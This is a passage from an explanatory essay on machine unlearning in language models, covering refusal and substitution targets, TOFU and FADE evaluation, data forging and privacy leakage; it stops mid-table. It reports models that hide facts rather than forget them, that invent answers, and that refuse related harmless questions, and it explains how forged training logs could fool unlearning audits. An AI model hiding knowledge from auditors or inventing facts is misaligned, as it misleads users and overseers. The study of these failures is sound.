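The method takes a lot of computation to set up, because estimating the contributions required thousands of extra models. A shortcut that needs a thousandth of that computation gave worse results, though still better than the older methods. All the experiments used image classifiers with few classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and Georgiev and colleagues expect that extending the method directly would take a great deal of computation. For now, someone unlearning the novelist's birthday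 needs another way to choose a target.

### Aiming for a chance score

Gu and colleagues aim for 25 percent, the score expected from blind guessing, on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of hazardous biology. Some methods pursue it by making the model's predictions as uninformative as possible. One maximises the entropy of the next token, which spreads the probability evenly. Another, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on text from the forget set by training it towards a random vector u:

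RMU forget loss = average over tokens of ‖activity − c × u‖²

The constant c sets the length of the vector.

Neither objective specifies a sensible reply to an open question. If a model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the names of the twelve months would together get less than 0.04 percent, and the reply would be gibberish. The retain loss usually prevents this, but it doesn't determine what the model says instead. When Gu and colleagues asked a model unlearned with RMU about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of its heart risks, the model invented a description of the drug.

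A chance score is an attractive target because anyone can check it without a retrained model, but a ruined model can also reach it. A variant of NPO lowered Llama 3 8B's score on WMDP-Bio from 71 to 26 percent, closer to chance than any other method in that comparison, but the number of general-knowledge questions the model answered correctly fell from 1,720 to 2. A target of exactly 25 percent may also be too low for an undamaged model, because a model that never saw the hazardous material can still score above chance.

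### Training a fixed refusal

To avoid gibberish and hallucinations, Singh and colleagues train towards a fixed reply, "No idea", which they repeat and cut to the length of the old answer. Their loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, and it changes the model gently at first. Suppose the model gives the next token of "No idea" a probability of q. The total size of the push on the model's scores is

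- 2(1 − q) for the usual loss, −ln q
- q(1 − q) × ln((1 + q)/q) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence

If q starts at 0.001, the usual loss pushes nearly 300 times as hard. The retain loss doesn't push back at that point, because the model hasn't changed yet, so the usual loss can do a lot of damage in the first few steps.

After training with the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the loss, the model no longer gave any of the 100 facts, and its average score on related questions fell only from 60 to 56 percent. Its replies to general requests won 48 percent of comparisons with the original model's replies, while a model trained towards "No idea" with the usual loss won 36 percent. Changing the target from "No idea" to "Don't know that" also removed all the facts, so the exact wording matters little.

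A fixed refusal can spread to questions the model should still answer. Singh and colleagues tested this with 400 questions on related topics, each asked in ten wordings. Of the 4,000 replies, 3.4 percent were refusals and another 0.8 percent repeated fragments of one. The combined rate was 0.5 percent for questions about space missions and 9.0 percent for questions close to the Cod Wars. The rates are probably higher for topics outside the retain set used in training, because all 400 questions came from that set. In the novelist's case, unwanted refusals would be most likely for questions about similar writers whom the developer left out of the retain set.

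The model may also learn to withhold a fact instead of losing it. Gu and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B to refuse questions about hazardous biology, and it still scored 70.7 percent on the multiple-choice test, compared with 71.1 percent before. They take this as evidence against "I don't know" as a training target. But the sample replies they give from their training data are safety refusals, such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." A model can learn to give such replies without losing any knowledge, so the experiment is a poor test of training a model to admit ignorance.

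Singh and colleagues' test of forgetting has the opposite weakness. It uses open and fill-in-the-blank questions, so a model that kept a fact but always replied "No idea" would pass. They got better evidence by training the unlearned models further on the retain set, which can bring back facts that are only hidden. The model unlearned with the usual loss then recovered 51 percent of the facts. The one unlearned with the Jensen–Shannon divergence recovered 23 percent, or 3 percent if the unlearning had lasted twice as long.

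### Giving the model someone else's facts

A developer can train the model to give a plausible substitute answer instead of a refusal. Eldan and Russinovich did this in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), an early attempt at unlearning in language models. They replaced Harry Potter's name in a passage with an ordinary one, such as Jon, and recorded what the model predicted next. They then finetuned the model to make the same predictions after the original name. The resulting model sometimes switched from one name to another mid-reply.

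Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, turned this into a more general procedure. Applied to the novelist, it works like this:

1. Replace her name in a text with another person's, and instruct the model to use what it knows about that person.
2. Record the model's probabilities for the next token.
3. Move any probability on the other person's name back to hers, so that the model doesn't learn to change the subject.
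4. Repeat this with more names, average the results, and finetune the model to match the average.

Because only the person's name changes, the model can keep other facts in the same text. In the paper's example, the model should forget the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach but still know that the town of Rantzau, which his biography mentions, is in Holstein. The procedure can also use invented texts about a person, so the developer doesn't need the true facts to delete them.

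Averaging over many writers changes the target a lot. Suppose the developer uses only one other writer, and the model is 90 percent sure that this writer was born in June. The novelist's target is then 90 percent June, a confident guess. If the developer instead uses 100 writers from her country whose birthdays the model knows, and 10 of them were born in September, the target for September is about 10 percent, which matches the pattern in her country. The list of names is therefore a reference class. Liu and colleagues in principle weight everyone in the world equally, which would give a poor target for her native language.

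They include "not fabricating facts" among their criteria for success and report that averaging over several names reduces hallucination. But a spread-out target doesn't by itself teach a model to say it doesn't know.

Reasoning models need a different approach because they may write "March" in their reasoning even if they leave it out of the answer. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) say that refusal training can fail to prevent this. They also object that it makes models refuse similar but harmless questions, and that a consistent refusal can show outsiders what the developer deleted.

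Their method has the original model write an answer that changes the facts, and then a line of reasoning that leads to that answer. In each round, they sample replies from the model being trained and train it to prefer the invented reply to its own. If the forgotten fact reappears in a new form, the next round can train against that too.

Li and colleagues describe the ideal reply as what the model would say if it had never seen the forgotten facts. Their target differs from this in at least one way, because a model that knew nothing about the novelist would sometimes correctly guess March, whereas the target answer must be wrong. The invented reasoning also makes a false answer worse for users, because it gives them an apparent reason to believe the answer.

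### Borrowing the answers to unseen examples

In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) argue that making a model wrong about an example isn't the same as making it behave as if it had never seen it. They take their target from examples that really are new to the model. For each batch of pictures to forget, they draw a batch of unseen pictures with the same mix of classes. They average the original model's predictions for the unseen batch to get a distribution q, and train the model's predictions p for each forgotten picture towards it:

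forget loss = average over the forgotten pictures of Σ q ln(q/p)

The researchers compared their unlearned model with a retrained one on four measures of accuracy and forgetting. When they unlearned 10 percent of the training pictures in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average gap between the two models was 3.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the next-best method. But the unlearned model's accuracy on new pictures was 53 percent, while the retrained model's was 59 percent. On an easier set of pictures, another method came closer to retraining.

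Mirlach and colleagues also tested three ways of choosing the unseen pictures: matching the mix of classes, drawing at random, and picking the ones most similar to the forgotten pictures. In the same Tiny-ImageNet test, the gaps were 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3 points. The design makes such similar results likely because every picture in a batch gets the same target. If a batch contains ten equally common classes, a picture of a cat gets a target of roughly 10 percent for each class, including "cat", whichever unseen pictures supplied the average. We therefore can't learn much from this experiment about how much the choice of comparison group matters for a single fact, where using a country or the whole world can change the answer.

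These experiments covered only images, but the idea could still be useful for language models. A developer could ask the original model about writers from the novelist's country who never appeared in its training text, and use the average of its replies as the target for her. If the original model abstains for 80 percent of these writers, the unlearned model should learn to abstain for her 80 percent of the time. If the original model invents a month for all of them, the unlearned model will learn to invent one for her too.

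### Whether an invented answer is dishonest

Gu and colleagues would count that last outcome as a failure. They define honest unlearning by two requirements. The model must keep its usefulness and honesty on everything it retains, and it must really lose the forgotten knowledge while acknowledging the gap consistently. A reply about forgotten material is dishonest if the model

- confidently reconstructs what it was supposed to forget,
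- invents an explanation or a substitute, or
- admits uncertainty but gives that up when the user rephrases the question or mildly presses the point.

They apply the demand for consistency only to factual or high-risk questions, since varied answers to creative requests do no harm.

One study tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biology: one that trains refusals, three that scramble or flatten what the model has learned, and five based on gradient ascent or NPO. The researchers asked the models 1,200 open questions and counted refusals. After each refusal they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They calculated the rate of lasting refusals by multiplying the refusal rate by the share of refusals that the model maintained after this follow-up. After unlearning with RMU, which preserved general ability well, the model refused 1.4 percent of the questions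 at first and only 0.2 percent after the follow-up.

They also added "I don't know" as a fifth option on the multiple-choice test. After NPO, Llama 3 8B chose it 71.0 percent of the time because the model had learned to avoid the first four positions. When they replaced the option's text with "I like the weather in California", the model still chose it 71.1 percent of the time. When they shuffled the options, NPO's rates fell to 19 and 18 percent, about what random choice among five would give. None of the nine methods met the whole definition.

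Gu and colleagues argue that substituting a made-up fact misleads users more than admitting uncertainty, because nothing in the reply shows that the model lacks the information. They add that substitution works best for a named person or character and has no obvious equivalent for a broad field such as biology.

*TULIP* and *Position* take the opposing view that the right answer is whatever a retrained model would give, even if it is invented. Georgiev and colleagues and Mirlach and colleagues also measure success by how closely an unlearned model matches a retrained one. There is a reasonable argument for this view. If a model invents birthdays for every obscure writer, the whole model is at fault, and a writer who asks for her data to be deleted is not asking for that fault to be repaired for her alone. A refusal that is unusual for the model might also reveal that she had made the request.

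These standards can conflict. Liu and colleagues include a setting that trades closeness to a retrained model against their other criteria, which include not inventing facts. But the conflict depends on how the comparison model handles unfamiliar questions. Georgiev and colleagues remark that any useful model could serve as the standard if it doesn't depend on the forget set, so a developer can choose one that abstains. Kang and colleagues showed that the finetuning examples largely determine whether a model abstains on unfamiliar questions, so a developer can teach the model to say "I don't know" about obscure writers in general and then unlearn the novelist's birthday until the model treats her like the rest. The model's answer about her would then be honest without singling her out. If the model still invents answers about other obscure writers, the developer has to choose between letting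 it mislead users about her too and making her an exception.

### Forgetting first and refusing afterwards

Some recent work treats forgetting and refusing as separate tasks. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) does so for models that handle images as well as text. Gu and colleagues remove the knowledge with RMU or a related method, BLUR, and then apply their own method, ReVa. They ask the unlearned model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, and record its internal activity just before it replies. They average these recordings to get a "refusal vector", r. ReVa uses RMU's loss with r in place of the random vector u, so the model learns to react to forgotten material as it does to an unanswerable question.

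| Method, on Zephyr 7B | Refused at first | Kept refusing after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then finetuning on refusals | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

ReVa has to be applied after the model has forgotten the knowledge. When Gu and colleagues applied it to a model that still had the knowledge, the model refused only 2.4 percent of the questions and scored 65 percent on the multiple-choice test, the same as before. With both RMU and ReVa, the score was 31 percent. ReVa took about 6 minutes of training, compared with 211 minutes for ordinary finetuning on refusals.

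The figures for lasting refusals may be too high. A model that replies "Yes" to the follow-up counts as standing by its refusal, so a tendency to say yes would raise its score. In a longer test with naturally reworded questions, the refusal rate after ReVa fell from 64 percent in the first round to 25 percent in the fifth. The models also chose "I don't know" on fewer than one in ten multiple-choice questions. If the novelist's model had learned to abstain this way, a user who kept asking, or who offered it a list of months, could still get an invented birthday.

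## Testing whether an unlearned model matches one that never saw the data

Researchers usually test unlearning by measuring how closely the unlearned model's answers match those of a model retrained without the data, whether or not those answers are good.

### What counts as a match

Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two models retrained on the same data with different seeds will differ a little. As Triantafillou and colleagues explain, the formal definition therefore compares all the models that retraining could produce with all those that unlearning could produce. For every set R of possible models, it requires

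P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in R) + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. The tolerances ε and δ are small numbers.

Suppose R is the set of models that give March the highest probability as the novelist's birth month, and 8 percent of retrained models are in R. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, between 7.2 and 8.8 percent of unlearned models must also be in R. A method that always made another month the most likely would fail, because some models that never saw her birthday give March the highest probability by chance.

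Feldman's memorisation score measures how much unlearning should change an answer. It is the probability that a model gets an example right after training on it, minus the probability that it gets the example right without that training. If these probabilities are 95 and 8 percent for a woman's birth month, the score is 0.87. For her native language, the score is close to zero if nearly everyone in her country shares it.

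Triantafillou and colleagues also argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two goals that need different retrained models for comparison. A developer may want to undo the effect of particular documents, which they call untraining, so the comparison model is retrained without only those documents. Or the developer may want to remove a whole concept or behaviour, and the forget set only gives examples of it, so the comparison model must be retrained without every example of it in the training text. If 40 pages describe how to make a toxin and the developer has found 10 of them, a model retrained without those 10 will probably still be able to give the recipe, so matching it would achieve the first goal but not the second.

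### TOFU's invented authors

Retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much for a routine test, so researchers run smaller tests. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They finetuned one copy of a small language model on all 4,000 pairs. For comparison, they finetuned other copies on all the pairs except those about 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors don't exist, these copies show how the model responds to questions about people it never encountered.

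When the researchers first asked GPT-4 to invent authors without specifying any details, it gave most of them birth dates in the 1970s, particularly in August. A model with similar tendencies might guess such facts correctly without being taught them, so the researchers chose the birthplaces, birth years and several other details themselves.

To measure what a model still knows, they calculate a truth ratio for each question:

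truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

The average covers five wrong answers, and each probability is adjusted for the answer's length in tokens so that long answers don't score worse just for being long. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one wrong answer changes only the genre, to "Romance". If the adjusted probabilities are 0.8 for the right answer and 0.2 on average for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.25. If a model assigns right and wrong answers similar probabilities, the ratio is about 1. The researchers use a paraphrase of the right answer because finetuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

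Maini and colleagues then collect the truth ratios for all the questions about the deleted authors, once from the unlearned model and once from the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. They call this p-value the forget quality. Before any unlearning, it was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for one model with 20 authors to forget. They decided against comparing raw probabilities because two models retrained with different seeds can give different probabilities.

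A p-value is an awkward measure of success because it depends on the number of questions. A largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 with the 40 questions about 2 authors, but about 0.0000002 with the 400 questions about 20 authors. A high p-value may therefore only mean that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. The test also compares the two sets as wholes, so a model could retain one deleted fact and be unusually wrong about another without changing the result.

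None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality above 0.05 when unlearning 2 authors. Some did when unlearning more authors, but the resulting models were no longer usable. When asked about the plans of the invented author Raven Marais, one unlearned model began a sentence and then repeated the word "running". Months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for 2 authors.

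*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, and forget quality remains one of its main scores. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports an average forget quality of 0.91 for forgetting 10 authors and 0.67 for 20. Its method leaves the original model unchanged. It flattens the model's confident predictions with a higher temperature, then multiplies each token's probability by a classifier's estimate that the token fits the retain set. A good forget quality score can mean little, however. In the same comparison, RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity, scored 0.53 for 10 authors, but the resulting model's answers about real authors had no overlap with the correct ones.

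### A better score with the same answers

A model's forget quality can also improve while the model still reproduces data it was meant to forget. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, then used gradient ascent to try to make it forget 2 authors. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is perfect and −2 means a p-value of 0.01. Forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet when they asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the deleted authors, the model repeated word for word the training answer that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

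The paraphrases had hidden this. The unlearned model gave them probabilities similar to the retrained model's, but it still gave the original answers a very high probability. When Cho and colleagues used the original answers instead of the paraphrases, forget quality fell to −31.05. (A comparison of 40 truth ratios with 40 others can't go below about −22.7, so this figure must come from a larger comparison or a different calculation.)

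A score of −5.03 is still a clear failure, since it means a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. Researchers often compare methods by which one raises the score most, but here the score rose a long way without the model forgetting those answers, so it would be a mistake to treat the rise as progress.

### Comparing everything the models might reply

Cho and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on a fixed list of answers. They call it FADE, and it compares the replies that each model actually produces:

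FADE = E_retrained[ln(P_retrained(reply) / P_unlearned(reply))] + E_unlearned[ln(P_unlearned(reply) / P_retrained(reply))]

E_retrained is an average over replies sampled from the retrained model, and E_unlearned is an average over replies sampled from the unlearned one. The first term is large if the retrained model often gives replies that the unlearned model almost never would, and the second is large if the opposite is true. Identical models have a FADE of 0. The researchers sample 100 replies to each question. They also calculate FADE between models retrained with different seeds, since we shouldn't expect an unlearned model to match a retrained one more closely than two retrained models match each other.

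None of the five methods tested, which included NPO, training on refusals, and gradient ascent with and without a retain loss, brought the model nearly as close to a retrained model as two retrained models are to each other. With both versions of gradient ascent, the model moved further from the retrained one as unlearning went on. With NPO and refusal training, it often levelled off far from the retrained one. A newer method, IHL, had almost perfect forget quality for 20 authors, but the model answered a question about one author's father by repeating "the".

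*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by looking for paths between two models' parameters along which errors stay low. Its results for straight paths suggest that most approximate unlearning methods work differently from retraining.

A model can have a high FADE without remembering anything. Suppose a retrained model abstains on the novelist's birth month 1 percent of the time and otherwise picks a month at random. The original model says March 95 percent of the time, names another month 4 percent of the time and abstains 1 percent of the time, which gives a FADE of 4.8. An unlearned model that abstains 99 percent of the time and otherwise picks a month at random has a FADE of 9.0, so it is further from the retrained model than the original was, even though it no longer reveals her birth month. FADE also compares exact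 wordings, so two models that give the same facts in different words will count as different.

### What retrained models have in common

Cho and colleagues list the ten most likely answers that one retrained model gives about the profession of an invented author's father. They also give the probabilities of those answers in two models retrained with other seeds and in the unlearned models. Converted to percentages, with different wordings added together, three of the professions look like this:

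| Profession | Retrained A | Retrained B | Retrained C | Trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% | Under 0.0001% |
| Dermatologist | 22% | 44% | 32% | Under 0.0001% |
| Massage therapist | 9% | 2% | 0.2% | Under 0.0001% |

Retrained models consistently agree on the dermatologist, but the probability they assign to the videographer varies more than a hundredfold. This only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that retrained models consistently agree on a small group of plausible guesses. A developer who retrained only once might therefore mistake that model's most probable guess for the target.

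The model trained to refuse was likely to reply "My understanding doesn't cover that subject", which retrained models almost never say. Cho and colleagues count such refusals as a failure, because a model that lacked the knowledge would be unlikely to produce them. But every question in TOFU's finetuning data is answered, so by Kang and colleagues' reasoning the retrained models learned to answer even questions about people they knew nothing about. If the data had included abstentions, FADE would probably have favoured a different kind of unlearned model. The other likely replies from the model trained to refuse said the father was a civil engineer. That isn't among retrained model A's ten most likely answers, so it probably came from the deleted data.

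Image models gave more consistent results. Cho and colleagues finetuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures in about 50 artistic styles, leaving out Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. When asked for a picture in Van Gogh's style, models trained with different seeds all drew in the same wrong but recognisable style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy patterns in the background. An unlearned model would have to reproduce this style to match a model that was never taught Van Gogh's.

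| Van Gogh's style | Pictures a classifier didn't recognise as Van Gogh | FADE from a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 108.2 |
| Another retrained model | 99% | 1.9 |
| EDiff, an unlearning method | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD, an unlearning method | 100% | 209.4 |

EDiff and ESD succeeded by the usual measure, whether a classifier still recognises the style. But their pictures had hardly any style at all, unlike those from the retrained models. All four methods tested moved the model further from the retrained one for all three artists.

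Some of the agreement between seeds may come from their shared starting point, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was almost certainly pretrained on Van Gogh's paintings. The retrained models therefore lacked only this dataset's version of his style. Models that started from different random parameters might agree less.

The original model's seed matters too. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 seeds and applied each unlearning method ten times to every one. Researchers commonly train one model and repeat only the unlearning. If they train I models and unlearn each one J times, the variance of their average result is

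(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

σ²_train is the variance between trained models, and σ²_unlearn is the variance between unlearning runs on the same model. Repeating the unlearning reduces only the second term. For a method called UNSIR, the variances for accuracy on the forget set averaged 38.6 and 22.9. Ten unlearning runs on one model would give an average with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. One run on each of ten models would reduce it to 2.5 points.

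For most methods, results varied more between trained models than between unlearning runs. They also usually varied more than the results of retraining did. Training more models takes longer, but finetuning a billion-parameter model on TOFU took Lanyon and colleagues only about ten minutes.

### Whether different data can produce the same model

All these tests assume that a model trained without some data is a well-defined standard for comparison. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) challenges this by showing that different datasets can lead to the same parameters. A developer who could have reached the current model without the novelist's page could claim that the model already counts as unlearned and leave it unchanged.

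At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples, works out how each would change the parameters, and applies the average change. If the changes from single examples have a variance of σ², the average over a batch of b examples has a variance of σ²/b, so large batches nearly all have about the same effect. The developer can therefore search for a batch that leaves out the novelist's page but changes the parameters almost exactly as the real batch did. After replacing every batch that contained her page, the developer has a log of a training run that appears never to have used it. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In a test with a small model that reads handwritten digits, batches of 1,000 reduced the error in matching each step to about one millionth.

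They compare the trick to building a Lego castle from borrowed blocks and painting one friend's blocks to look like another's. They conclude that neither the finished parameters nor a log can prove unlearning. A developer can only show that they followed a suitable procedure, and someone else must be able to check this.

Forged logs are easier to detect than this suggests. Rerunning a training step can give a different result, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* and found that the errors from forging were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who reran the steps would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that, under an assumption about the data, a randomly chosen example has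 almost no chance of working as a substitute unless someone has engineered it.

These replies help an inspector who has the full log, but Thudi and colleagues' conclusion still stands for someone who has only the finished model. Comparisons with retrained models are still useful, however. Forging needs carefully chosen batches that ordinary random training would almost never draw, and the formal definition can exclude it by fixing how the developer draws batches as well as which data they use. A forged log also doesn't change the difference between a model that still gives March a 95 percent probability and ordinary retrained models that give it about 8 percent.

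### When the order of training matters

Developers usually train language models in stages, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* shows that the order of the stages can make it impossible for an unlearned model to match a retrained one. The proof concerns linear models with more parameters than they need. Two models are trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then go through identical gradient ascent on the same forget set. The gap between their predictions eventually grows at least exponentially with the number of steps, so after enough steps they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

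Gradient ascent can magnify small differences between models. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the example to forget has the answer y, so the error is (θ − y)². Each step of gradient ascent multiplies the distance between θ and y by a fixed factor, and it multiplies the difference between two such models by the same factor. If the factor is 1.1, two models that start 0.01 apart will be about 1.17 apart after 50 steps, although both received the same treatment.

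This leaves open what happens in the first few steps, or with more complicated models. The researchers therefore finetuned five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. Four stages of finetuning taught each model to follow instructions, answer questions about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, solve maths problems and refuse unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stayed in the same order. The researchers then used gradient ascent, NPO or a simpler version of NPO to make the models unlearn the refusals.

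In the larger models, the effect of unlearning on maths accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Forgetting was nearly always slowest when the refusals had come last. For Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of refusals by 2.9 when they had come last and by 7.2 to 14.9 in the other orders.

One could object that each order should have its own retrained model. That is a fair reply to the theorem, where the two models learned their datasets in opposite orders, but it works less well against the experiments. Removing the refusal stage leaves the same three stages in all four versions, so apart from the seed there is only one retrained model to match. The researchers didn't train that model, so their results don't show which order came closest to it.

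The result covers only methods that use the forget set alone and ignore the model's training history. It doesn't apply to methods that also use retained data, including most that add a retain loss. It also doesn't cover certified procedures that assume more access to the model or its data, or training designed to make later deletion possible. In one example of such training, a developer divides the data among several separate models and combines their answers. If the novelist asks for her page to be removed, the developer only has to retrain the model whose data included it.

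Access to retained data doesn't guarantee a match, though. In Cho and colleagues' test, gradient ascent with a retain loss still made the model less like the retrained one, and the unlearned model answered the question about the author's father by repeating "and" or "narratives".

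## Testing whether the answer reveals what was deleted

After a developer deletes the novelist's birth month, an outsider might still work out from the model's answers that she was born in March, or only that her birthday was once in the training text and somebody wanted it removed. Either counts as leakage. But people can also learn about her from public statistics and general knowledge, so a test for leakage has to compare what the outsider learns from the answers with what they could have learned anyway.

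### Leakage compared with what?

Statisticians who publish census tables faced this question long before language models existed. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that a published statistic discloses something about a person if it lets others determine a fact about that person more accurately than they could without it. His aim is usually stated as a rule that people should learn nothing about an individual from a database that they couldn't learn without it. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out that this wording is a paraphrase by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor. According to *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), Dalenius thought that eliminating disclosure was "not operationally feasible" because it would rule out too many useful statistics.

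In 2006 Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet the aim in general. Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An outsider has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The outsider can't work out her height from this alone, but can after looking up the average. Leaving Terry Gross out of the database wouldn't have prevented this.

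The general proof relies on a secret hidden behind a statistic that nobody can predict. Suppose the months are numbered 1 to 12, and a national statistic is equally likely to be any of those numbers. Someone who knows the novelist's birth month and the statistic publishes a hint saying that if you start at her birth month and count forward by the statistic, returning to 1 after 12, you reach 11. Without the statistic, the hint fits every month equally well. If the statistic turns out to be 8, she was born in month 3. A database is useful only if people can't already predict its answers, so for any useful database, some hint like this would reveal a secret when combined with the answers.

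Language models have the same problem. If a user knows that the novelist shares a birth month with a famous composer, a model that gives the composer's birthday also reveals the novelist's birth month. The developer can't prevent this by deleting data about her.

Dwork therefore changed the comparison. Instead of asking what people learn from having the database, she asked what changes when one person's record is in it. A randomised procedure K, which publishes results from a database, satisfies differential privacy if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible results,

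P(K(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D₂) is in S)

The number ε limits how much one record can affect the results. With ε at 0.1, including a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, or about 1.105. If an insurer who relies on the results would reject a woman 20 percent of the time without her record in the database, it would reject her at most 22.1 percent of the time with it.

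*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) illustrates the new comparison with a medical study. The study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary, a smoker, has to pay higher insurance premiums. Her premiums would have gone up whether or not she took part, so the harm came from the finding rather than from her participation. Similarly, suppose a model learns from other people's records that 10 percent of births in the novelist's country are in September. Applying this figure to her leaks nothing from her record, and neither does correctly inferring her native language from her country.

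The simplest way to satisfy the inequality is to add random noise to each published count. One person can change a count by at most 1, so with ε at 0.1 the noise has an average size of 10. An error of 10 hardly affects a national count of 50,000 September births, but it makes a count of 4 births in a village useless. That loss of accuracy is reasonable, because a statistic about a few people reveals a lot about each of them.

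Ordinary training doesn't satisfy the inequality for a small ε. Suppose a single page about the novelist raises the model's probability of replying "March" from 8.3 to 95 percent. The probability of a different reply then falls from 91.7 to 5 percent, a factor of about 18, so ε must be at least 2.9. With a much smaller ε, the model couldn't have learned her birthday from that page, and there would be little to unlearn.

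Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, that the formal definition of unlearning uses nearly the same inequality, but with the retrained model as the comparison. By this standard, leakage is whatever an outsider can learn from the unlearned model that they couldn't have learned from the retrained one. The definition doesn't limit what the original model revealed before the deletion request.

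### Forgetting too much

A membership inference test estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models usually give a higher probability to text they trained on, so an unusually high probability is a sign of membership. After unlearning, the model should give the deleted text about the same probability as similar text it never saw, neither higher nor lower.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built a score on this idea. They compare deleted passages with unseen ones and calculate the AUC, which in their setup is roughly the probability that a random deleted passage surprises the model more than a random unseen one. Their score is

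privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

A score near zero is good. A large negative score means the deleted passages still look too familiar to the model, and a large positive one means they look abnormally unfamiliar. The baseline is the retrained model's AUC rather than exactly 0.5 because the deleted passages may happen to be easier or harder than the unseen ones.

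In one test, researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on BBC news articles and then tried to make it forget some of them. The retrained model had an AUC of 0.47, so the score could range from −100 to about +113 percent. They accepted scores between −5 and 5 percent.

| Model | Score on questions about deleted articles | Score on questions about retained articles | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
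| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained articles | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1% |
| NPO, with training on retained articles | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8% |
| NPO, held close to the original model on retained articles | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8% |

Gradient ascent with training on retained articles scored 31.0 on questions about the deleted articles, close to the retrained model's 33.1. But it made the deleted passages so improbable that its leakage score was near the maximum. NPO with the same added training left a model that could still answer many of the questions, and it also made the passages abnormally improbable. Gradient ascent alone had the best leakage score in this test, though it narrowly missed the accepted range. The resulting model couldn't answer anything, however, so a low leakage score is useful only if the model still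 works.

Suppressing a deleted fact too strongly can reveal it. Suppose an unlearning method pushes the model's probability of March for the novelist to almost zero and spreads the rest evenly over the other eleven months. An outsider who asks many times will notice that one month almost never comes up.

Lee and colleagues' score compares whole sets of passages, so in a case like hers it could miss a leak about one person. It also requires the probabilities the model gives to particular texts. Chatbot users often see only the replies, so for them a refusal is the more obvious clue that something was deleted.

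### When a refusal is a clue

Suppose that a developer has deleted 1 name in 1,000, and that 95 percent of the deleted names draw a refusal. Let r be the share of other unfamiliar names that draw one. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a refusal means deletion is

P(deleted | refusal) = 0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × r)

An outsider may have other reasons for suspicion, so the last column shows the result for someone who already thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the developer deleted a particular name.

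| Other unfamiliar names that draw a refusal | Chance of deletion, starting from 0.1% | Chance of deletion, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 91% |
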